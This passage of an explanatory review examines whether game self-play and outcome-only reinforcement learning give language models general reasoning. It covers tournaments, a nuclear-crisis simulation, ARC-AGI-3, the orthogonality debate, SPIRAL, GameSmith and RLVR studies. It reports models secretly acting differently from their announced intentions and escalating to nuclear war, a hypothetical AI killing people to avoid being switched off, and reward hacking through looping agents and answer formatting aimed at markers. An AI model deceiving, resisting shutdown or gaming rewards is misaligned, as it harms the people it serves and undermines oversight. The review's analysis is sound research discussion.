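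That probability determines whether cooperation makes sense. Suppose the opponent cooperates until someone defects against it and then defects for ever. Cooperating throughout earns 3 per round, for an average total of 3/p. Defecting throughout earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + (1 − p)/p. The two totals are equal when p is 50%. They ignore the tournament's cap of 30 rounds. The table compares them with how often two of the models cooperated.

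| Chance of ending after each round | Total from cooperating | Total from defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Unlike OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini changed its play when matches were likely to end sooner. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third phase, while Gemini grew from two copies to 16. These counts overstate the difference in skill, because the rule for adding copies was designed to exaggerate differences in score. Gemini averaged 2.21 points per move and GPT-4o mini averaged 2.17.

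The models also explained each of their nearly 32,000 decisions. In a sample from the 75% tournament, Gemini cooperated only once when its explanation mentioned the length of the match, and in that case it had miscalculated the average length as four rounds. Payne and Alloui-Cros take this as a sign that the written reasoning guided the move, and the case fits their view, but it is only one example.

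The researchers also argue that random endings and unfamiliar opponents made memorised answers of little use. This is less convincing, because the prisoner's dilemma is one of the most discussed games, and defecting when few rounds are likely to remain is standard advice. Tit for tat appears by name in some of Gemini's explanations. The researchers also ran each main combination of model and match length only once, and used small models that are now old.

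A simple program did at least as well as the language models in most of these tournaments. It considers four possible types of opponent, updates the probability of each after every move, and plays the best response to the most likely one. In the 10% tournament with the newer models, it finished with seven copies, compared with three for GPT-4o mini and two for Gemini. Since a simple program can play this game so well, success at it is poor evidence of general intelligence.

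### Language models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a more complicated game and newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announced intention. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced one side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side was told.

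Apart from three games in which a model played itself, the results were:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline, and its opponents learned they could safely push further, but it often escalated near the end when there was a deadline. In one game, it avoided nuclear weapons for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack on the 19th, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced. In another game, Gemini wrote that this habit might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

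The models could therefore describe an opponent perceptively but still be badly wrong about what it would do next. They also never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

The rise in GPT-5.2's win rate from 0% to 75% is large, but it is based on 12 games. As Payne acknowledges, the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so some other feature of those scenarios may have contributed to the rise. Accidents happened in 86% of games. The instructions also gave each leader a personality, and one of these personalities was unpredictable, so Gemini's frequent claims to be unpredictable may have been partly role-play. The models played only each other, so their win rates don't show how they would do against a person or a simple program.

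Even so, these models could play a complicated game from a written description without practising it, which no version of AlphaZero could do. But they had learned from a great deal of human writing, including decades of work on nuclear strategy, so their play is weak evidence that optimising for outcomes alone, or competition between agents, produces general ability.

### Games without instructions

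Testing players on a game that nobody has written about avoids some of this difficulty. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made of turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to find out by experimenting what each action does and what counts as winning. *ARC-AGI-3* defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is close to Chollet's view of intelligence.

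*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early version of ARC-AGI-3 with six games of eight to ten levels each. Every level added something new, so a player who had only memorised the previous one would get stuck. The ranking depended on levels completed, with the number of actions as a tiebreaker. For the full benchmark, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) set out a plan to measure how efficiently people and AI systems learn by comparing how many actions they need. The benchmark therefore tests whether a player can learn from few trials as well as handle new rules.

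In the first two versions of the benchmark, the player infers a rule from fixed examples. The third version consists of games in which the player gets information only by acting. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that AI systems that did well at reasoning from fixed examples did poorly on the early version of these games, released in July 2025. Skill at inferring rules evidently did not guarantee skill at exploring. Models released since then may do much better.

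A model could score highly because it has become better at learning in general or because it has practised on many similar games. Half of the early games were private, but developers have known since 2025 what kind of games to expect. Chollet's formula would count such practice as experience, whereas a count of actions during the test leaves it out. Even a perfect score would not show how well the model handles tasks that are not games.

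### Does general intelligence include questioning one's goals?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that general intelligence involves more than being good at reaching goals. They call the ability to pursue whatever goal one has instrumental intelligence, and they give Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as an example. They use general intelligence to mean a collection of abilities at or above human level in every relevant respect. People can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, so Müller and Cannon reason that a generally intelligent machine could too. Häggström (2021) describes and disputes this argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

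Müller and Cannon use the distinction against a common argument that AI threatens humanity's survival. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think the conclusion doesn't follow because the first premise is about general intelligence and the second is about instrumental intelligence.

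Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent Go player. People who accept the argument expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone might improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that killing everyone is bad, or that it is better to keep promises. They consider it arbitrary to assume that it would reach the first conclusions but not these.

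Häggström replies that considering a thought is different from accepting it. A very intelligent machine can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it will reject the idea because it is false. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", and killing everyone doesn't change the number of wins, the Go player would be right to reject the claim that killing everyone is bad. The reply is weaker if some things are bad regardless of anyone's goals, and Häggström leaves part of that question open.

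Häggström also explains why such a machine would rarely change its goals. Suppose an AI that wants only to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal. It might switch if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy its paperclips unless it did, and promised it a huge number of them if it did. Even then, it would be switching for the sake of paperclips, and Häggström concludes that all intelligence can be seen as instrumental.

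Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reaches a similar conclusion by separating moral understanding from moral motivation. A person could teach ethics superbly and feel no desire to act on it. Some philosophers hold that a sincere moral judgement always motivates the person who makes it. They would say this person's judgements are not sincere, but Dung points out that this would not change how the person behaves, and the same would be true of a machine.

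Dung also cites reinforcement learning, in which designers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward. Some game-playing agents have learned to move in circles forever because this collected points. Skill at earning a reward therefore seems independent of whether the reward is worth earning.

These replies convincingly rebut the idea that intelligence guarantees good goals, but they are less informative about which goals training would produce. Häggström assumes a machine with a single final goal, and Dung suggests that the reward function determines a trained system's final goal. Evolution is a reason not to rely on this, since it selected for reproduction but produced people who want many other things. An agent with several conflicting aims might revise some of them in light of others, as people do.

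Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. If so, a highly capable machine with bad goals would be possible but unlikely. Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could train an agent to handle a wide range of difficult real-world tasks. If only some rewards can, training an agent to be generally intelligent would limit the goals it could end up with.

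## Does training language models on games improve their reasoning elsewhere?

AdA and the other agents trained in simulated worlds could act only in those worlds, so nobody could test whether playing had improved their algebra, for example. A language model can take the same exams before and after it learns a game. Some small models score about ten points higher on maths and science tests after practising noughts and crosses, poker and haggling, while others barely improve. Practice at step-by-step reasoning seems to explain more of the gain than competition does. Some of the gain may also come from models learning to put their answers in the place the marking program checks.

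### How a language model plays against itself

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three text games: noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation over resources. A single model plays both sides. On each turn, it reads the state of the game and which player it is, writes out some reasoning and gives a move. The only reward comes at the end of the game, when the winner gets 1 point, the loser gets −1 and a draw is worth 0, so this stage of training is outcome-only. *Stratagem* (2026), which builds on SPIRAL, points out that zero-sum games need no human annotators and no separate model to judge the play.

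The two seats are not equally good. The first player in noughts and crosses has an advantage, so a win from that seat shows less skill than a win from the other. SPIRAL therefore keeps a baseline for each seat in each game, which is a running average of the results from that seat. Suppose the first player averages 0.3 and the second averages −0.3. A draw then counts as −0.3 for the first player, who did worse than usual, and as +0.3 for the second. Within one game, the model's parameters θ change in the direction

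$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{p}\sum_{t \in T_p} (R_p - b_p)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t, p)\right]$$

Here p is the seat, T_p is the set of turns on which that seat moved, y_t is everything the model wrote on turn t, s_t is the state of the game, R_p is the final result and b_p is the baseline. The last factor is the change in the parameters that would make the model more likely to write y_t in that position. The update makes everything the model wrote from that seat, including any bad reasoning, more likely after a better result than usual and less likely after a worse one.

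Without the baselines, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to little more than a move such as "bet", and its average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

### Three small games

Training lasted 400 steps of 128 samples each. Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks. Six were maths tests, one had difficult science questions and one covered many subjects. For comparison, they trained other copies of each model to imitate 25,000 games played by Qwen3-32B, a much larger model. The table shows average scores in per cent. Qwen models are from Alibaba and Llama models are from Meta. "4B" means four billion parameters, "Base" means the model has had no training in following instructions, and "Instruct" means it has.

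| Model | Before | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat imitation on average for every model, which is a good result for outcome-only training, but the size of the gain varied widely between models. The DeepSeek model had already learned to reason at length and gained only 1.4 points. Llama gained only 2.0 points, although it started with the lowest score and so had the most room to improve.

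Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4%, achieving most of the gain from training on all three games. The whole solution to Kuhn poker fits in a small table, so the model can't have learned much strategy from it. More likely, it learned a way of working through problems that also helped with maths.

Liu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.1, label such habits in what the model wrote during 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. One habit is working through cases one at a time. For example, a player holding the jack works out that folding loses one chip and calling loses two, so it folds. Late in training, this habit appeared in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. Calculating expected values appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions. These results fit the idea that habits carried over, but working through cases is a standard way to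 do maths, which a model could pick up without playing poker.

The researchers also trained the model against opponents that never improved. When the opponent moved at random, training collapsed. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model's win rate rose from 0% at step 16 to 62.5% at step 384, but its reasoning scores improved less than in self-play. The self-play model won between 50.9% and 52.3% of games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take this steady rate as evidence that self-play kept the model learning, while the model trained against Gemini was exploiting Gemini's weaknesses. However, a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against a recent copy of itself, so the reasoning scores are better evidence for self-play than the win rates.

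### Games written by a language model

SPIRAL's games were written by hand, which limits how many a model can practise. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent more. It wrote each game inside a template that fixed how the scoring worked. A second model then independently programmed the game from the same rules, and the researchers rejected any game in which the two versions gave different outcomes. The 26 new games this produced, together with the three from SPIRAL, made 29 families, which the researchers expanded into 336 variants. Some variants changed only the notation, while others changed the board size or added a rule, such as a ban on opening in the centre.

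Training had two stages. In the first, Qwen3-32B played the games against itself, and Qwen3-4B-Base learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. In the second, the smaller model trained further through self-play. Its score across 13 benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 after the first stage and to 64.9 after the second.

These numbers can't be compared with SPIRAL's 44.5 because the averages come from different benchmarks. The same untrained model scores 34.0 on SPIRAL's eight tests and 45.5 on GameSmith's 13, which include logic and tracking puzzles that SPIRAL did not use. The gains, 10.5 points for SPIRAL and 19.4 for GameSmith, also don't show that GameSmith's method works almost twice as well.

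In the first stage, Li and colleagues compared several kinds of material for the smaller model to imitate. They kept the format and amount of training text the same, except in one version where they removed the reasoning and left only the moves.

| What the model imitated | Qwen3-4B-Base | Mistral-Nemo-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting score) | 45.5 | 43.1 |
| GameSmith games, reasoning removed | 28.8 | 8.4 |
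| The three SPIRAL games | 60.6 | 42.7 |
| Non-game reasoning problems | 60.8 | 53.7 |
| GameSmith games | 62.5 | 47.9 |

Training Qwen on games worked slightly better than training it on the non-game problems in logic, tracking and competition maths. For Mistral-Nemo, the non-game problems worked better by 5.8 points, and the three SPIRAL games slightly lowered its average. GameSmith's games also gave better results for the study's two other models, Qwen3-8B-Base and GLM-4-9B.

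Imitating the games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores most in logical reasoning, by 28.5 points, followed by spatial problems and tracking (18.9), maths (13.2) and knowledge (6.7). This order makes sense because games give plenty of practice at following rules and keeping track of a position but teach few facts. The maths result is more surprising, because the model scored 45.7 in maths after imitating games and 40.6 after imitating the non-game material, even though 43% of that material was competition maths. Li and colleagues note that many of the new games involve arithmetic, such as adding up the value of a hand, which may explain why they taught more maths than SPIRAL's games did.

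GameSmith is weaker evidence for outcome-only training than its final score suggests, because 17 of the 19.4 points that Qwen3-4B-Base gained came from copying a larger model's reasoning. Self-play added the other 2.4 points. It added 2.8 points for the larger Qwen model, 0.9 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.3 for GLM-4-9B.

Even these gains depended on a new way of calculating baselines. With hundreds of variants, the model rarely plays any one of them, so SPIRAL's running averages are unreliable. GameSmith combines the results of several plays of the same variant with a prediction based on the variant's rules and size and the player's seat. With SPIRAL's baselines instead, self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score only from 62.5 to 62.7, and further training made the model worse.

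### Does the model need an opponent?

If competition caused the transfer, games without it should help much less. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MARSHAL* with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and give hints about what to play. They trained Qwen3-4B, which already reasons well, on either a small version of Hanabi, noughts and crosses or Kuhn poker. The rewards depended on more than the outcome, because the model also gained or lost points for the format and length of its replies and, in Hanabi, gained a point for each card played correctly.

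| Training | Model working alone | Two models debating | Two models cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7 | 72.5 | 79.1 |
| Noughts and crosses | 63.5 | 75.0 | 80.2 |
| Kuhn poker | 61.4 | 74.5 | 81.5 |
| Small Hanabi | 62.1 | 73.7 | 81.5 |
| All three | 62.8 | 76.0 | 82.2 |

The scores are averages over seven maths and knowledge benchmarks. Training on Hanabi worked about as well overall as training on the competitive games. Competitive games helped a little more in debates, which would make sense if the model had learned to argue against a rival, but the differences are small. Some of the largest individual gains come from very few questions. For example, the model trained on all three games scored ten percentage points higher when cooperating on AIME, a 30-question maths exam, which means it got three more answers right.

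*MARSHAL* also contains the nearest thing to an independent check on SPIRAL. In the same tests, a SPIRAL-trained version of Qwen3-4B working alone averaged 63.8, compared with 60.7 before training. This supports the claim that self-play can help, but the gain is much smaller than the one Liu and colleagues found with the less fully trained base model, and almost all of it comes from two of the seven benchmarks.

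A language model can benefit even without playing games. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained small game-playing networks on four board games through self-play. They turned the networks' calculations into written explanations that compared possible moves and the opponent's likely replies. Qwen3-4B-Base then practised choosing moves and answering questions about positions. A frozen copy of the model, which could see the explanations, guided its wording. Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six maths benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6.

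In the control experiment, the explanations came from a simple program following fixed rules, without self-play or search, and the maths average still rose to 33.9. Skilled play therefore accounted for only 2.7 points of the 12.5-point gain. The full method also barely changed two other models' scores. Llama-3.1-8B went from 19.5 to 19.2, and Qwen3-8B went from 74.9 to 75.0 when it could reason at length before answering.

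The best evidence for competition is that models seem to learn more from opponents that improve than from opponents that don't. SPIRAL's results support this, as do those of Yuan and colleagues. They found that a model trained at noughts and crosses against a fixed expert became better at that game than the self-play model, but worse at Connect Four. A model trained at Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored exactly zero in all the other games, including another form of poker, which is so low that it may have stopped giving valid moves. These results are a good reason to prefer self-play when training on games, but they don't show that models learn more from games than from single-player problems.

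Researchers can also turn maths problems into a competition. In *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had one model solve a problem and another criticise the solution. The critic tried to help if the solution was wrong, but tried to talk the solver out of a correct solution. The solver could not tell which the critic was doing, so it had to check its own work. After two rounds of training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on the MATH-500 maths benchmark rose from 49.4% to 51.7%. Because the model trained on maths problems with known answers, the result shows that an opponent can help a model learn maths, but not that skill at games carries over to other tasks.

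### How much does variety help?

In GameSmith, which gives the clearest answer, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1 after imitating games from four families and 63.5 after imitating games from 23, with the amount of practice held constant. The biggest improvement came between four and eight families. With all 29 families, the average rose from 57.0 to 62.3 as the number of examples grew to about 1,000, and then stayed level.

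Molfetta and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained models on games with altered rules. The average maths score was 39.2, compared with 36.6 for the ordinary set of games. As with the agents in XLand and AdA's worlds, a wider range of tasks led to broader improvement.

Still, variety accounts for only part of the gain. Training on four families raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 45.5 to 59.1, and in SPIRAL, training on one tiny game worked almost as well as training on three. The model seems to learn to reason carefully before it answers from the first few games, and further games add less.

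### Better answers or better formatting?

Many programs that mark a model's answers look for the final answer in a box, which the model draws with a typesetting command. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from a question about a runner's speed. Before training, the model wrote that the correct answer was "B) 5 m/s". After training, it wrote a B in a box. Both answers were right, but a program that read only boxes marked only the trained model's answer correct.

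Lyu studied models trained on maths with checkable answers and tested them on multiple-choice questions from other subjects. He marked the same responses twice, first with programs copied from public code and then with a program that also recognised answers written as ordinary text. Across four pairs of 7B models, the trained models' average gain over their starting models was 22.5 points under the first marking and 4.0 under the second, so 82% of the original gain came from formatting. For one pair of 32B models, formatting accounted for only about 2% of the gain, because the starting model already put its answers in boxes when asked.

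These models trained on maths, so the 82% does not apply directly to games. But SPIRAL and GameSmith both train a model to finish with a boxed move, which could produce the same effect. SPIRAL's results show signs of something similar. Its base model won 0.2% of its games of Pig Dice, a simple dice game, against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 97.6% after training only on noughts and crosses. Playing noughts and crosses doesn't teach a model about dice, so the base model probably lost because it failed to give usable moves.

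The SPIRAL-trained model in *MARSHAL* raises the same suspicion. Its biggest gain was on AQuA, a multiple-choice maths test, where its score working alone rose from 39.8 before training to 51.2 after. But the untrained model scored 80.7 on that test when two copies debated. Such a large jump suggests that the model working alone was losing marks for some reason other than poor reasoning, perhaps the way it presented its answers, though debate may also have improved its reasoning.

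Teaching the boxed answer format is not enough on its own. GameSmith's version with the reasoning removed taught the same format, yet Qwen3-4B-Base fell to 28.8, far below its starting score. The reasoning in the games clearly matters. However, this version also taught the model to answer without thinking, and the damage from that could hide a gain from better formatting. Re-marking the game-trained models' existing answers, as Lyu did, would separate the two effects without new training.

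### What random rewards can do

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems, rewarding its answers at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the model's score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when the rewards were correct. Lyu notes that rewarding it merely for including a boxed expression raised the score by 13.8 points. Random rewards did little for the Llama and OLMo2 model families, and sometimes made them worse.

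*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same set-up and found the same contrast. Random rewards noticeably improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, or harmed it. They also made little difference to the version of the Qwen model already trained to follow instructions. Part of the explanation may be that the Qwen base model performed poorly with the standard chat layout, so its score before training understated its ability.

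Researchers disagree about what else is going on:

- Qwen may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a newer benchmark that it could not have seen, only correct rewards gave reliable gains.
- The training method may favour existing habits. It uses clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of a piece of text. With random rewards, clipping may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that these updates mainly change how varied the model's output is. It also argues that its own training problems were not among those used to train Qwen, but this does not rule out that Qwen had seen the test.
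- The starting model may simply need to be strong enough. Some researchers calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to matter, and they have found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. In one experiment, the researchers replaced maths problems with random text and rewarded an OLMo-2 model at random. The results differed sharply depending on whether the random text came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Their explanation is that the instruction can prompt useful behaviour the model already has, and that random updates sometimes strengthen that behaviour.

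The game experiments seem to show a similar pattern. SPIRAL and the method of Molfetta and colleagues both produced large gains on Qwen base models and little or nothing on Llama. But the benefits are not confined to Qwen. Octothinker gained 8.0 points in SPIRAL, and GLM-4-9B gained 10.8 from imitating GameSmith's games.

Liu and colleagues argue that random rewards cannot explain their results, because training against a random opponent failed. That check is useful, but it does not test random rewards. Moves still affect who wins against a random opponent, so the rewards carry information about the model's play. A closer test would keep SPIRAL's games and self-play but decide each winner by a coin toss. If the maths scores still rose by ten points, the gain would not have come from rewarding wins.

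## Does outcome training create new abilities or bring out existing ones?

The language models that improved by playing small games had already learned a great deal from human text, so it is unclear which of their abilities came from the games and which they already had. Researchers have argued over the same question on a much larger scale in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks a model's answers to maths or coding problems. RLVR makes models far more likely to solve a hard problem at the first attempt, but it is less clear whether RLVR lets them solve problems they could not solve at all before.

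### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known experiment comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a large model that had only been pretrained. They skipped the usual next stage, in which a model imitates worked solutions, because they suspected that human examples would limit what it tried. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the model received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It was also rewarded for following a format in which it wrote its reasoning before its answer.

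The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved its score on the 2024 AIME maths exam from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%. The model's reasoning also changed in ways that nobody had directly rewarded. It grew much longer, and the model checked its work more and tried other methods. At one point, the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often when rechecking a step.

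DeepSeek then built a second model, R1, by combining reinforcement learning with imitation and rewards for being helpful. The table compares the two models' scores in per cent.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| Editing code in several languages | 12.2 | 53.3 |
| Following precise instructions | 46.6 | 83.3 |
| General requests, judged against another model's replies | 24.7 | 87.6 |

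R1-Zero did about as well as R1 in maths and better in science, but much worse on the other three tests. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning. Rewarding it only on reasoning problems did not make it good at everything else.

Guo and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the starting model. They conclude that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, which hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power can bring out. But a jump from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that the model learned to solve new problems, or that it became more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve.

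### One attempt or 256?

Yue, Chen and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If p_i is the chance of solving problem i in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the expected score on N problems is

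$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

The trained models did better than their base models when each had one attempt, but with many attempts the base models caught up and sometimes overtook them. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, notes that this result held across several training algorithms, model families and kinds of task. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR mainly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions the base model could already reach.

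A test with two problems shows how the scores can cross. Suppose the base model solves each problem in 5% of attempts, while the trained model solves the first in 90% of attempts and the second in none. Training has raised pass@1 from 5% to 45%. But the trained model can never score more than 50%, however many attempts it gets, while the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts and reaches 99.4% at 100.

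Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found a similar crossover when they trained two Qwen base models on maths. These are the scores, in per cent, on 120 AIME problems:

| Attempts | 4B base | 4B trained | 8B base | 8B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 28.3 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| 64 | 43.3 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 57.4 |
| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
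| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

The differences at 256 attempts are small, so the base models have caught up with the trained models but are not clearly better. Still, if training had taught the models to solve many new problems, the trained models should still be ahead at 256 attempts.

### Why learning can stall

Part of the explanation lies in how the training turns rewards into changes. R1-Zero and the other models in this dispute mostly learned through a method called group relative policy optimisation. For each problem, the model writes a group of G attempts, and attempt i gets a reward r_i of 1 or 0. The method then compares each reward with the group's average:

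$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

Here r̄ is the average reward in the group, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For that problem, the rewards push the model's parameters θ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where x is the problem and y_i is the text of attempt i. As in SPIRAL's update, a positive A makes an attempt more likely and a negative A makes it less likely.

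If one attempt in eight is correct, its A is about 2.65 and each failure's is about −0.38, so the model moves strongly towards the successful attempt. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average of 0, so every A is zero and so is the whole sum. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* and point out that the same happens when every attempt succeeds. That does little harm, since the model can already solve the problem, but when every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn.

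If the model solves a problem with probability p, all G attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^G, assuming that the attempts are independent.

| Chance of success per attempt | All 8 attempts fail | All 64 attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 66.3% | 3.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem, only about one in 125 groups of eight attempts will include a success it can learn from. Larger groups are more likely to include one but take more compute, and no group will include one if the chance is zero.

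Zero-sum games don't have this difficulty, which gives them an advantage over a fixed set of hard problems. Any game that isn't drawn has a winner. Even if two players know nothing about Kuhn poker, one of them will win each hand, so there is always something to reinforce. But a win shows only that one player did better than the other. A terrible player can beat a worse one, whereas the correctness of an answer to a maths problem doesn't depend on how anyone else did.

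The calculation covers only the effect of a problem's own rewards. Practice on other problems also changes the network, and may raise its chance of solving a problem it has failed on every attempt so far.

Outcome training can also make a model less likely to solve some hard problems, even over many attempts. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition maths in three separate runs. The average pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, slipped from 69.1% to 68.3%. Pass@256 fell by 39 points on "boundary" problems, which the base model solves less than 10% of the time but has a better than 40% chance of solving within 256 attempts. Zhou attributes the damage to training on easier problems, which makes the model favour its usual approaches, rather than to groups of failed attempts rewarding wrong answers.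 A rare approach that would have worked may disappear before the model tries it often enough to be rewarded.

To test this, Zhou changed the training for problems that the base model failed eight times out of eight. On those problems, the model received no reward, only a penalty for drifting away from the base model. Its pass@256 rose to 73.0% and its pass@1 to 29.0%, so outcome training does not have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve. But the evidence is limited to one model and two maths benchmarks, and some of Zhou's figures are hard to reconcile. The average number of lost problems is 654 among the boundary problems but only 201 among all problems.

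### Changing one word in 25

Zhang and colleagues studied how training changes the text a model writes. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The researchers had the 4B base model answer the AIME problems and, at each token, compared its first choice with the trained model's. When the two differed, they used the trained model's choice. Otherwise, the base model wrote the token as usual.

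They used the trained model's choice for only about 4% of the tokens, yet this recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1. They also tried several simpler changes to the base model.

| Method | Correct at one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" at set points | 4.5% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same start, plus the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
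| The trained model's choice wherever the two models disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The trained model usually begins with "Alright", and making the base model do the same achieved about a third of the gain from training. Making the base model copy the trained model's habit of writing "Wait" worsened its performance. The trained model seems to have learned when a pause is useful, which a fixed rule can't reproduce.

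These results support the view that training brings out existing abilities, because the base model wrote 96% of the text and carried out most of the calculations. But the answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so the other 4% amounted to roughly 250 substitutions per answer, and each one affected what the base model wrote next. In a sample of successful answers, three-quarters of the substitutions were ordinary changes of wording. Even so, the results don't show that the base model could have found the right steps without the substitutions.

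The researchers also tested whether training only makes the base model's most likely answers more likely. They used a sampling method that strengthens the base model's existing tendencies without training. On MATH-500, this recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training for three pairs of models. On the harder AIME problems, it did no better overall than always picking the most likely next token. The method also left more of the long answers unfinished, so a better method might recover more of the gain.

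Combining the models kept some of the base model's variety. Among 16 answers to a problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the trained model 3.2 and the combination 9.7. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems, about six percentage points more than either model alone, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Even so, the trained model's choices seem to be useful for more problems than it solves alone in 256 attempts.

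### Can practising simple steps create a new skill?

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that outcome training can create new abilities by improving old ones. Suppose a problem has five steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%. In a group of eight attempts, all eight will fail about 98% of the time, so practising the whole problem teaches the model very little.

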